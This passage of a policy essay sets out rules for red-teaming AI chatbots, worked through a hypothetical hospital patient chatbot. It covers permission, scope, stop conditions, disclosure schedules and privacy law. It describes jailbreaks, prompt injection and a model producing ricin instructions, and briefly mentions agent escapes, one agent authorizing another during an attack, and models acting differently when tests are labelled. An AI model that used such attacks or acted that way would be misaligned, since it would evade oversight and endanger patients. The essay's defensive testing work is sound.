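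Cloud hosts have solved a simpler version of this problem with standing policies for customers' tests. Microsoft has required no advance approval for tests on its Azure cloud since June 2017, although outside testers need written authorization from the resource's owner. This works because one customer's machines are reasonably separate from another's. AI customers share a model, so a jailbreak that testers find on a hospital's chatbot may also work on a bank's. A developer could still publish a standing permission for customers to authorize tests of their own products with invented data, on condition that the developer also receives the results.

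Without standing permission, testers have to ask each company individually. Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026) report in *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* that they asked several companies for permission to attack closed models, got no response and left those systems alone. That was a responsible decision, but it also shows that a company can avoid an awkward test by not replying.

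Anthropic requires a qualified person to review medical advice, including triage, before it reaches a patient. A hospital whose chatbot advises patients directly may avoid asking for permission to test it, because an honest request would reveal that the hospital is breaking this rule. A developer that wants to hear about such products should give customers time to fix the problem before cutting off their access.

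None of these companies can consent on behalf of patients or outsiders. A patient who accepts a chatbot's terms hasn't agreed to wait while a nurse responds to an emergency that testers invented, and Hugging Face never agreed to take part in OpenAI's evaluation. Testers can't ask for consent beforehand because they don't know who will be affected, so the rules have to keep the test away from patients and outsiders.

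### The scope of a conversation

Security testers usually work from a list of machines or products. A 2025 copy of Microsoft's rules for testing its cloud lists Azure, Microsoft 365 and its generative AI service, which includes Copilot. The list shows that Copilot is in scope, but not whether a tester may pose as a suicidal teenager, upload a forged lab result or send 5,000 messages.

The scope of a conversation therefore has to cover topics, invented identities, uploaded documents and the number of messages. It also has to cover the tools the chatbot can use, because they let it act outside the conversation. Asking about a drug is harmless if the chatbot can only answer, but may not be if it can also order the drug.

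Testers control only what they send. A question about headaches may return a stranger's personal details or an illegal image, so the rules also need to cover how testers should handle output they didn't request.

The system may also change during the test. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on June 9, 2026. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company suspended the model for all users three days later, after the US government restricted it over a reported jailbreak. When the model returned on July 1, it had a new classifier, a smaller AI system that blocks risky requests. A month-long test starting at release would have covered two systems, with a gap of almost three weeks between them.

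A single conversation may involve more than one model. When the new classifier blocks a request to Fable 5, Anthropic notifies the user and sends the request to an older model, Opus 4.8. Anthropic also warns that its classifiers may change in response to feedback. Testers should therefore record the time of each message and, if they can, which model answered it.

It is usually better for a deployer to keep repairing the system during the test and give the testers a log of every change. Freezing the system until the test ends would make patients wait for unrelated safety repairs.

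### How instructions shape the findings

Testers' instructions also affect what they find within the scope. Feffer and colleagues reviewed 228 examples of AI red-teaming, 38 by people and 190 automated. The instructions ranged from a single sentence to more than 500 words. Some only told testers to make the AI behave badly, while others named one risk and divided it into categories. Instructions for people frequently included rules about what not to do. Instructions for AI agents often told them that no ethical constraints applied, which seems unwise after the escapes of 2026.

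Feffer and colleagues then took five real sets of instructions, from Anthropic, Meta, AISI, the security company Gray Swan and the South Korean university KAIST. They had an AI model rewrite each set for three kinds of harm (physical, psychological and loss of autonomy) at three levels of detail, which produced 45 sets. For physical harm, the broadest version named only "physical harm", the next named loss of life, and the most specific also named instructions for making the poison ricin.

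The same attacking model wrote 100 prompts from each set and refined them against five target models, for a total of 22,500 attacks. Some responses were unusable, which left 20,812 for another AI model to grade.

| Feature of the instructions | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Broad, intermediate or specific risk | 18.3%, 16.1%, 17.3% |
| Short, medium or long text | 18.0%, 14.9%, 19.2% |
| With or without examples | 21.7%, 14.4% |
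| With or without a definition of harm | 15.1%, 18.7% |

Highly specific instructions did better than intermediate ones only for psychological harm. For the other two kinds, attacks succeeded less often as the instructions became more specific. Feffer and colleagues estimate that changing the kind of harm typically shifted the odds of success by a factor of 1.24, almost as much as changing the target model, which shifted them by a factor of 1.31.

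The evidence on examples and definitions is weaker than the evidence on risk. Feffer and colleagues varied the risk deliberately, but examples and definitions came with particular templates, so other features of those templates may explain the differences. A single AI model graded all the answers, but the main patterns held when the researchers repeated the experiment with a more capable proprietary model as the attacker and then as the target. Nobody has shown that human testers respond to instructions in the same way.

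The study is still a good reason to publish the instructions along with the results, as Feffer and colleagues recommend. If a hospital tells its testers to look for wrong drug doses and they find none, it has learned very little about how the chatbot handles talk of suicide. A sensible approach would be to give some testers a broad brief and others a specific one, under the same limits on what they may touch. The testers may do better without a definition of harm, though clinicians need one to grade the answers.

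### Dangerous text and leftover traces

Proof that an AI safeguard has failed may itself be dangerous. One model gave Feffer and colleagues a story containing instructions for making ricin. They printed enough to show the technical detail and cut the text before the operative steps. They are keeping the full set of attacks and answers private, but will share it on request with researchers and the developers' safety teams.

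The text can also harm the people who have to read it. Feffer and colleagues read accounts of murder, abuse and self-harm while checking their results. Sinha and colleagues recommend limiting testers' exposure to such content and offering them support afterward, protections that a contract for testing door locks doesn't need.

Some text and images are illegal to possess. Longpre and colleagues found guidance on child abuse material in only one of the 12 reporting systems they compared, the AI Incident Database. A well-meaning tester using one of the others could commit a crime by attaching such material as evidence.

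Security rules mostly limit what data testers can take. Anthropic's bounty, for example, forbids them to download or keep any data they find. Tests of a chatbot also need a rule about what happens afterward to the statements testers enter. The chatbot may remember a false statement, as Doctronic's did, or copy it into a medical record. A hospital can clear the memory of a test account, but correcting a record is harder because someone may already have acted on it. If a developer trains a new model on the conversation, nobody can simply delete it from the model, so the developer has to agree before the test to exclude the testers' accounts from its training data.

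Labeling test accounts makes the cleanup easier. Microsoft asks participants in its AI bounty to include "MSOBB" in their test account names where possible. A hospital could do the same, as long as it keeps the label out of the chatbot's input, because a model may behave differently when the input identifies the user as a tester.

Deleting everything would destroy the evidence. If the patients are invented, testers can keep the transcripts so that others can check the results. They should delete any real person's data as soon as they have reported the leak.

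### Disclosure without a complete repair

Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* deals with flaws in ordinary software. Its waiting periods of 30 and 45 days apply to flaws reported from January 2027 and end early if a patch comes out. A vendor that is making progress can get 14 more days. If attackers are already using the flaw, the target is seven days. After a patch, Anthropic generally waits another 30 days before publishing the full technical details, to give users time to install it.

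This timetable assumes that someone can write a patch that closes the hole. Anthropic thinks full protection against jailbreaks is "probably impossible". The new classifier for Fable 5 blocked the reported jailbreak in over 99% of cases, but it also stopped harmless coding requests more often. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of getting through, someone who tried 100 times would have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. Anthropic says the answers that still get through are not detailed enough to help an attacker, so the repair may well have been good enough. But someone has to judge whether a repair's failure rate and side effects are acceptable, and a fixed deadline can't replace that judgment.

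Opinions differ on how long such repairs take. Barton-Cooper and Gleave quote Google as saying that fixing jailbreaks "requires long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts". They reply that some methods can block a whole class of jailbreaks given a few examples. Both claims may be right, because a company can quickly block one class and then face another.

Sinha and colleagues point out that computer security has dealt with flaws like this before. Spectre, a family of flaws in computer processors, has no general fix, and the protocol that directs traffic across the internet is insecure but too widely used to replace. Engineers block the attacks they know about and add other defenses to make new ones harder. Sinha and colleagues suggest treating a type of attack as a lasting weakness and each working version as a separate flaw. A company could then close a report about one jailbreak without claiming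 to have solved jailbreaking. They also expect some AI flaws to need longer waiting periods.

Waiting periods also work poorly when one flaw affects many companies. *Whisper Leak* (2025) describes an attack that lets an eavesdropper guess the topic of an encrypted chatbot conversation from the size and timing of the data. The researchers began notifying 28 providers in June 2025. OpenAI and xAI dealt with the problem in August, Mistral in September and Microsoft in October. Others declined to fix it, and several never answered despite repeated messages. The researchers published in November. A 90-day limit would have expired before Microsoft's fix, but waiting for every provider to fix the flaw would have delayed publication indefinitely.

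Those 28 were only the providers. In May 2026, *Policy Pulse*, a newsletter from disclose.io, asked what a disclosure period should look like when a flaw affects every customer who builds on a model. A hospital, for example, may never hear about a flaw in the model it rents. Longpre and colleagues found little evidence that developers share reports with competitors, who may have the same flaw. Majumdar and colleagues suggest letting organizations subscribe to a disclosure center's reports about particular models, so the hospital could follow reports about the model it rents.

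Until such a center exists, researchers have to alert other companies themselves, and some companies' rules make this difficult. Anthropic's public bounty lets researchers report similar flaws to other companies, but Barton-Cooper and Gleave think the nondisclosure agreements for private jailbreak programs leave it unclear whether researchers may do so.

### Publishing early or late

If a repair will never be complete, waiting for one means never telling the public. Some companies also don't respond to private reports. Barton-Cooper emailed SpaceXAI in October 2025 about a jailbreak that produced clear instructions for a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply. *NLP Security and Ethics, in the Wild* (2025) also argues for publishing working code in suitable cases, because attackers will find the time to rebuild an attack from a description, while defenders are short of time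 and need the code to test their systems. It still advises researchers to warn the affected companies 60 to 90 days before publication.

On the other hand, a published attack works against every company that has not fixed the flaw, and their users may have no way to protect themselves. Early reports can also cause more alarm than the flaw warrants. Fable 5 was suspended after researchers at Amazon reported that they had gotten the model to identify software vulnerabilities. Anthropic later found that several less capable models could identify the same ones. Anthropic had an obvious interest in playing down the report, but if its finding is correct, customers lost a model for almost three weeks over something other models could already do. A hospital's patients could lose a useful chatbot in the same way.

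Publishing can also be legally risky. According to *Policy Pulse*, a federal judge ordered the deletion of published research on attacking iPhones in July 2026, on the grounds that it revealed trade secrets.

Much of this conflict disappears if the warning and the method are published on separate dates. The warning's date can be fixed whether or not a repair exists, while the method's date can depend on how well the repair works and whether other affected companies have had time to act. A bad answer to an ordinary medical question involves no secret method, so only the warning needs a date.

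Companies should also take a flaw more seriously when it can't be fixed soon. For flaws outside its listed categories, OpenAI's safety bounty considers a reward only if there are discrete steps to fix them. Anthropic's draft scale for rating jailbreaks lets staff raise the rating if no fix is likely soon. Anthropic's approach makes more sense for users, because they are exposed to a flaw for longer when a fix is slow to arrive.

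### Failures in 1 conversation in 200

Suppose a hospital's chatbot gives dangerous advice in 1 conversation in 200, and each conversation carries the same independent risk. The chance that *n* conversations all go well is 0.995^*n*, which first falls below 5% at *n* = 598. A tester therefore needs about 598 conversations for a 95% chance of seeing the failure at least once. If patients have 100,000 conversations each month, about 500 of those conversations will contain dangerous advice.

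Suppose the tester reports one of these failures and the company repeats the conversation 20 times. It has a 90% chance of seeing nothing wrong. If the company accepted only failures it could reliably reproduce, it would reject the report, and about 17 patients a day would continue to get dangerous advice. OpenAI's 50% threshold, which applies only to attacks that hijack an agent, is 100 times the failure rate here.

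Reliability is a reasonable criterion when there is an attacker. Anthropic's draft scale gives a lower score to a jailbreak that takes many attempts, because the attacker has to make them. With an ordinary medical failure, patients unknowingly make the attempts themselves.

Even 598 conversations give only a rough estimate of the failure rate. The tester should expect about three failures. If exactly three occurred, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 1 in 970 to 1 in 70, or about 100 to 1,500 failures a month. A company shouldn't dismiss such a report for being imprecise, since even about 100 failures a month is serious.

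Checking a repair takes more work. If the company claims it has cut the failure rate below 1 in 2,000, it would need about 5,990 conversations without a failure to support the claim with 95% confidence. At exactly 1 in 2,000, there would still be 50 failures a month. Most of this testing should run on a copy of the system, with a smaller number of live conversations to check that the copy behaves like the original.

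Real failures are also less evenly spread than this calculation assumes. For example, the chatbot might fail nearly always when patients describe chest pain as "pressure", and almost never otherwise. A tester who repeated one wording 598 times could then find a failure rate near 0% or near 100%, and neither would reflect the risk to patients as a whole. Testers should therefore vary the wording and report how they chose it. If a wording causes a failure every time, the company can easily reproduce the failure, even though few patients will use those words.

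A company that can't reproduce a rare failure still has evidence that outsiders lack. If its privacy rules allow, it can search its own records for similar conversations and ask a clinician to review them. A failure that 20 repeats would probably miss should turn up hundreds of times in 100,000 conversations.

### What carries over unchanged

Testers of AI systems still need written permission. When someone testing a hospital's system poses as a suicidal patient or tries to extract records, the conversation looks the same as one with a real patient or a thief. Staff can tell the difference only if they have a document that names the accounts, dates and people involved.

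They also need named contacts who will answer at any hour. A contact who could switch off a function would have been more useful to Mindgard than Doctronic's support desk, just as DeMercurio and Wynn needed someone with authority over the courthouse.

The rule on minimal data needs no changes either. Anthropic forbids testers from exploiting a flaw beyond what is "minimally required" to prove it exists, and this limit makes as much sense for a patient's record that appears in a chat as for one in an open database.

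Testers have a duty to stop when they reach a real person's data, when a bystander may be in danger, or when someone responsible for the system tells them to. Only a named person should be able to restart the test, which would rule out one agent giving another the go-ahead, as happened during the attack on Hugging Face.

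## A worked example: rules for testing a hospital's patient chatbot

The hospital in this example and its figures are invented. Its chatbot has about 100,000 conversations with patients a month. After one conversation in 20, it drafts a note for the nurses, who decide whether to call the patient. The hospital bought the chatbot from a vendor, which built it on a model from another company, the developer. The hospital wants outside testers to attack the chatbot while patients are using it.

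Real hospitals have good reason to test their chatbots. 24x7 reports that the patient-safety organization ECRI ranked AI chatbots as its top hazard for 2026. When ECRI asked chatbots whether a surgical electrode could go over a patient's shoulder blade, several answered yes, although that placement can increase the risk of burns.

Much of the current guidance comes from the Health Sector Coordinating Council, an industry body that the government recognizes but that has no regulatory authority, according to the College of American Pathologists' *New guide addresses cybersecurity risks in health care AI* (2026). The council's *Health Industry AI Cyber Governance Framework Implementation Guide* (May 2026) scores AI systems from 0 to 15 for risk. This chatbot would plausibly score 11, with three points for its direct effect on patients and two each for its influence on decisions, its autonomy,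 its data and its potential for bias. That score would make it high-risk, and the guide recommends red-teaming high-risk systems before launch, after major updates and at least once a year in use. Its section on red-teaming covers what to attack and how often, but not how to keep the attack away from patients. The clauses below are meant to do that, though a lawyer would have to adapt them.

### Permission and accounts

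> 1. The hospital, the vendor and the developer each sign these rules before testing starts. Each lists the systems it controls and permits the named testers to attack them on the stated dates. During the test, these rules override any conflicting contract between the signatories.

Each company can give permission only for its own part of the system. The last sentence is there because an ordinary purchase contract may forbid the test. The Health Sector Coordinating Council's *Third-Party AI Risk and Supply Chain Transparency Guide* (April 2026) offers hospitals sample terms for buying AI. One forbids the customer to "attempt to extract the AI model". Another makes security assessments and performance benchmarks confidential, for a suggested five years after the contract ends. A hospital that copied both terms might need the vendor's consent to run some of the tests and to share the results.

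The main problem with this clause is that it gives three companies a veto, and the company with the weakest safeguards has the most reason to use it. A small hospital can't make a large developer reply. If the developer won't sign, the hospital should leave out jailbreaks and prompt injection, but it can still check how the chatbot answers ordinary questions. The council's May guide suggests that hospitals with few resources rely mainly on the vendor's red-team reports and test their own connections to the product. A vendor's report is weaker evidence if the vendor chose the testers, so the hospital should ask who they were and what they were not allowed to try. When the contract comes up for renewal, the hospital should also ask for the right to test.

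> 2. Testers use only the 20 accounts in the annex, all of which belong to invented patients. Testers may pose as these patients, upload forged documents and try to make the chatbot break its rules. They hold at most 40 live conversations a day. The vendor and the developer keep these conversations out of their training data.

Under the May guide, a chatbot for patients must identify itself as AI and direct emergencies to human clinicians. It must not give a specific diagnosis, prescribe a drug or tell someone to stop a prescribed treatment. These are obvious targets, so testers should try to make the chatbot break each rule.

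A clinician should invent the patients from scratch. Software can generate realistic patients from real records, but the results may still reveal information about the people in those records. The guide recommends testing for such leaks before the data leaves the institution.

Invented patients tend to be too tidy, however. Real patients misspell their medicines, leave out the important symptom and have long, confusing medical histories. The clinician can imitate some of this, but the test will still be better at finding failures than at measuring how often real patients encounter them. To estimate that, the hospital's own staff would have to review real conversations, which raises privacy and ethics questions.

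### The copy and the live system

> 3. Testers start on a copy of the chatbot that is not connected to real records or working nurses. They use the live system only to answer written questions that they cannot answer by testing the copy, and the hospital's patient safety officer approves each question. Up to 10 of the 40 daily conversations may be exploratory.

Testers should do most of their work on the copy, including the thousands of repeats needed to find rare failures. The Coalition for Health AI (2025), an industry group, has published a free framework for testing health advice chatbots, which could supply some of the first questions. The framework is for chatbots that give "non-clinical" information, so the hospital's clinicians would have to add cases about urgent symptoms and medicines. Testers need the live system to check things like whether its filters match the copy's, or whether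 a note written at 3 a.m. reaches the night nurse's queue.

A copy can quickly become outdated. The council's April guide warns that vendors may reset security settings during an update, so the live chatbot could have a flaw that the copy lacks. Its sample contract requires 30 days' notice of planned updates and a trial of each on the hospital's test system before release. Testers should also ask the copy and the live chatbot the same 50 harmless questions each week and investigate any marked difference in the answers.

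Approved questions also can't target a flaw nobody has thought of. The ten exploratory conversations, which are subject to the same limits on accounts and notes, give testers some chance of coming across one, as Mindgard did at Doctronic.

> 4. The hospital sends notes from test accounts to a separate queue and marks each one TEST after the chatbot has written it. A nurse with no patients waiting reads them, but nobody acts on them. The hospital removes the notes from the live system within a day.

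Forty test conversations a day would add only about 1% to the chatbot's traffic. But testers choose alarming cases, and if every test conversation produced a note, the nurses would have 24% more notes to read. Before each session, the testers should send a harmless note and wait for the nurse to confirm that it arrived in the right queue.

Labeled notes can't show whether a busy nurse would notice a dangerous one. That may be the most important question, given how physicians fared in Barrit's experiment, but answering it doesn't justify making real patients wait. The hospital can study it in a simulation, with off-duty nurses and an ethics board's approval.

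### When to stop

> 5. Testers stop at once if a real patient's data appears, if a test message reaches a clinician who is treating patients, or if the chatbot's typical reply takes twice as long as it did at the same hour a week earlier. The patient safety officer on duty can halt the test for any reason, and only that officer can restart it, in writing.

A dangerous answer to an invented patient is not on the list, because testers need to repeat the question. They must still report the answer the same day.

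The May guide's template for AI incidents puts the head of security in command and makes the chief medical officer or the patient safety officer responsible for clinical safety. For a live test, it makes more sense to give a clinical officer the power to halt testing, because the worst outcomes are clinical and stopping has very little downside. The officer needs a deputy for nights and weekends, and both need a phone number that the testers have tried.

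Turning off the chatbot itself is a bigger decision, because patients may depend on it. The May guide calls for more than one person to authorize high-impact shutdowns of an AI system. It also requires a manual fallback, which staff must practice at least once a year. This hospital's nurses could not handle 3,300 conversations a day themselves, so the hospital should be able to block one topic or tool and leave the rest of the chatbot running.

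Testers may worry that the officer will halt the test when the results become embarrassing. The officer should therefore have to explain any halt in writing within a day, and the final report should include the explanation. The testers could appeal to the chief medical officer, but they would have to stay off the live system while they waited.

### If a real patient's data appears

> 6. Testers try to extract only invented records. If a real patient's data appears, they stop, note the time and account, and phone the hospital's privacy officer within an hour. They do not share the data. They keep any automatically saved copy locked until the privacy officer has taken what the investigation needs, then delete it. An outside testing firm that may see patient data signs a business associate agreement first.

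The Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA), the main federal privacy law for medical records, applies to hospitals and to their business associates, the companies that handle patient data for them. *The Responsible Use of AI in Healthcare (RUAIH)*, from the Joint Commission and the Coalition for Health AI, advises hospitals to sign business associate agreements when AI work involves patient data, and to share only the minimum data necessary. This test requires no patient data, so a hospital following that advice would share none.

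The US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) treats an impermissible use or disclosure of patient data as a breach unless the hospital can show a low probability that the data was compromised. The hospital must consider at least four factors: what the data was and how easily it identifies someone, who received it, whether that person actually saw or acquired it, and how far the hospital has reduced the risk.

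One exception that could help testers covers unintentional access by someone acting under the hospital's authority, if the access was in good faith and within the scope of that authority, and nobody later misuses the data. A signed scope is therefore useful evidence under privacy law as well as hacking law. Testers who deliberately extract real records can hardly call the access unintentional, but those who aim at an invented record and get a real one have a much better argument, which is the reason for the clause's first sentence.

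The exception would cover only the testers. If the same flaw had already exposed records to other patients, the hospital would have to assess those disclosures too, so it should search its logs as soon as the testers call. The hospital must notify patients affected by a breach without unreasonable delay, and within 60 days of discovering it. It must report a breach affecting 500 or more people to HHS within the same limit, and must also notify the local news media if the breach affects more than 500 residents of a state. It can report smaller breaches to HHS annually.

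The vendor also has up to 60 days to notify the hospital, which is far too long when the chatbot is still leaking data. The April guide suggests a two-day contractual limit for reporting privacy breaches involving AI.

Testers can target only invented records with little loss of realism if the system stores and protects them in the same way as the real ones a thief would go after. The hospital should confirm that it does, because a test account with unusual permissions could hide a leak or create one.

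### When a test becomes research on people

> 7. Someone from the hospital's ethics office who is not on the test team reads the plan and decides in writing whether the test makes anyone a research subject. Testers ask the ethics office again before they observe staff or read real patients' conversations.

In its guidance on quality improvement, HHS defines research as a systematic investigation designed to develop or contribute to "generalizable knowledge". A human subject is a living person whom a researcher interacts or intervenes with to obtain data, or about whom the researcher obtains identifiable private information. A project needs ethics board review if it is research, involves human subjects, isn't exempt, and is either funded by HHS or otherwise covered by its rules. The table applies these criteria to the example.

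| Activity | Likely answer |
|---|---|
| Questioning the chatbot as invented patients | No human subjects |
| Checking whether this hospital's nurses follow an established procedure for reviewing notes | Quality improvement, so no review under these rules |
| Planting errors in notes to learn how often nurses in general miss them | Research, with the nurses as subjects |
| Studying identifiable patient conversations to learn how people use medical chatbots | Research, with the patients as subjects |
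| Studying existing conversations that researchers cannot link to anyone | No human subjects |

A hospital can publish a quality project without ethics review as long as the publication makes clear what kind of project it was, according to NIH (2026), the federal medical research agency. But if staff later expand a local project into a study of human subjects, they need review at that point, as the University of Illinois tells its researchers. UMKC's *Not Human Subjects Research (NHSR)* warns researchers that the FDA has its own definitions of research. If the chatbot counts as a medical device, the project may need review under those definitions too.

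Nurses who know about planted errors will look for them, so researchers studying what nurses miss may have to plant the errors without telling them. A board can waive consent if the risk is minimal, the waiver doesn't harm the subjects' rights or welfare, and the study would be impracticable without it. Where appropriate, the researchers must tell the subjects afterward. A simulation could meet these conditions, but planting errors during a real shift probably could not, because a nurse might call the wrong patient first.

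Ethics review can take weeks, and many tests won't need it. But a tester can easily label a project "quality improvement" to avoid the wait, so someone else should decide whether that label applies. A review board may also overlook the risk that a manager could use the results against nurses, so the hospital should promise not to record results by name.

### Who hears, and how soon

> 8. The signatories follow the schedule below, and no confidentiality term delays it. A clinician grades each finding. If the testers and the hospital disagree, the more serious grade applies until an outside clinician decides.

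| Finding | Hospital, vendor and developer hear | Interim measure | Other users of the model hear | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patients are in danger now, for example from advice to sleep off chest pain | Same day, by phone | Same day: send the topic to nurses or switch off the function | Within 24 hours | Warning once a clinician has checked the wording, full account after 30 days |
| An attack could expose records or alter notes | Same day, by phone | Same day: switch off the tool that the attack uses | Within 72 hours | Summary after 45 days, even if the repair is incomplete |
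| Harm is possible but slow, for example from outdated advice on diet | Within 5 working days | Correct or block the answer | Within 30 days | Summary after 60 days |
| Harm is unlikely, for example when the chatbot is rude | In the final report | None | No separate notice | Final report, within 90 days |

The two council guides differ on how fast a vendor should warn a hospital. The sample contract in the April guide allows 2 hours for critical incidents and 24 for others, while the May guide allows up to 72 hours for a compromised model. Same-day notice is justified here because, if this chatbot gave dangerous advice in 1 conversation in 200, a three-day delay would mean about 50 more conversations containing it. The hospital should also identify the patients who have already received the bad advice and have a nurse call them.

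Switching off a function can also do harm. Someone who would have asked the chatbot about a rash at midnight may ask nobody, or go to an emergency department. The April guide's standard is whether the risk of harm outweighs the benefit of continued operation. This is sensible but hard to apply in an hour, so the patient safety officer should decide before testing begins which functions the hospital can do without. Staff should save the model version, instructions and logs before anyone repairs the fault, but this shouldn't delay the switch-off.

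The hospital doesn't know who else uses the model, so the vendor and the developer have to pass on the notice. They may object that a warning after 24 hours will often be wrong, and that it will embarrass them in front of customers and competitors. Labeling the finding as unconfirmed in the first notice addresses the first objection. Embarrassment is a much weaker reason for silence, because another hospital's patients could be getting the same answer.

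The clause overrides confidentiality because the usual exceptions are too narrow. The April guide's sample contract preserves each party's obligation to report safety events to regulators, but it doesn't mention warning other hospitals or the public. The Joint Commission and the Coalition for Health AI recommend treating AI errors and near misses as patient safety events and sharing them without names through bodies such as Patient Safety Organizations, which collect confidential reports. That would help hospitals learn from each other, but it wouldn't warn patients. If the chatbot is a medical device, the FDA's reporting rules also apply.

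The published account should state what the chatbot did, which version did it, how many times it failed and in how many attempts, and what the companies changed. It should leave out any text that still makes the chatbot break its rules. The testers should give that text to the developer and an independent expert. If an ordinary question produced the dangerous answer, the account should quote the exact wording so that patients can recognize the problem.

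### An outsider who finds a dangerous answer

Suppose a woman asks the chatbot on the hospital's website about her father's blood thinner. He missed a dose yesterday, and the chatbot tells her he should take a double dose today, which could cause bleeding. She has no contract with the hospital and wasn't trying to test the chatbot.

She should first ask a pharmacist or doctor what her father should do. She can then save the conversation and report it to the hospital the same day. She could also reasonably ask the question again a few times from her own account, as any worried user might. A rare failure may not recur, so she should report the original answer even if every later one is correct. She shouldn't try jailbreaks, upload forged records or invent an emergency, since a nurse might respond.

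If nobody replies within a day or two, she could go to the vendor, the state health department or the press. She can also warn other people immediately. HIPAA binds the hospital and its business associates, not a relative describing her own conversation, though she should ask her father before revealing anything about him. Telling the hospital first is still better if she can reach it, because it can block the bad answer for everyone.

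Her situation would be more sensitive if the chatbot had shown her a stranger's record. She should close it, tell the hospital and share it with nobody. She wasn't acting under the hospital's authority, so the exception for unintentional access probably wouldn't apply, and the hospital would have to assess the disclosure as a possible breach. Written confirmation that she kept no copy would help show that the risk was low.

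HackerOne suggests that a public safe harbor may help distinguish research from a reportable breach under some privacy laws, but a hospital shouldn't assume that a general promise on its website gives every visitor authority under HIPAA. HackerOne's other advice suits hospitals better. The company recommends that an organization never withdraw protection retroactively and that protection apply by default, without requiring people to accept terms first, since someone who finds a dangerous answer by chance is unlikely to have read the policy.

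A hospital's policy could read:

> If our chatbot gives you an answer that seems dangerous, call this number at any hour. You do not have to prove that it will happen again. A clinician will call you back the same day. We will not sue you, report you to the police, close your account or change your care because of an honest report, even if you had not read this policy. If you see another person's information, stop, tell us and do not share it. You may publish what happened to you. If you know a way to make the chatbot break its rules, please give us 45 days before you publish the method. We cannot make these promises for the companies that supply the chatbot, but this page shows whether they have made them too.

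The promise about care is specific to medicine. A patient who depends on the hospital for dialysis may be more afraid of annoying it than of a lawsuit.

The draft policy protects people who report a problem. It doesn't invite strangers to experiment on the live chatbot, which patients need, though hospital lawyers may worry that it does. Even a careful outsider couldn't test the live chatbot safely, because an invented question about chest pain might send a note to a nurse. The hospital could instead put a public copy on its website, with no patient records and no connection to the nurses, and let anyone test it within a daily limit. The hospital would need the vendor's and the developer's agreement, and somebody would have to pay for the computing. But a clinician who suspected a problem could then run 50 invented cases without asking permission or taking up a nurse's time.
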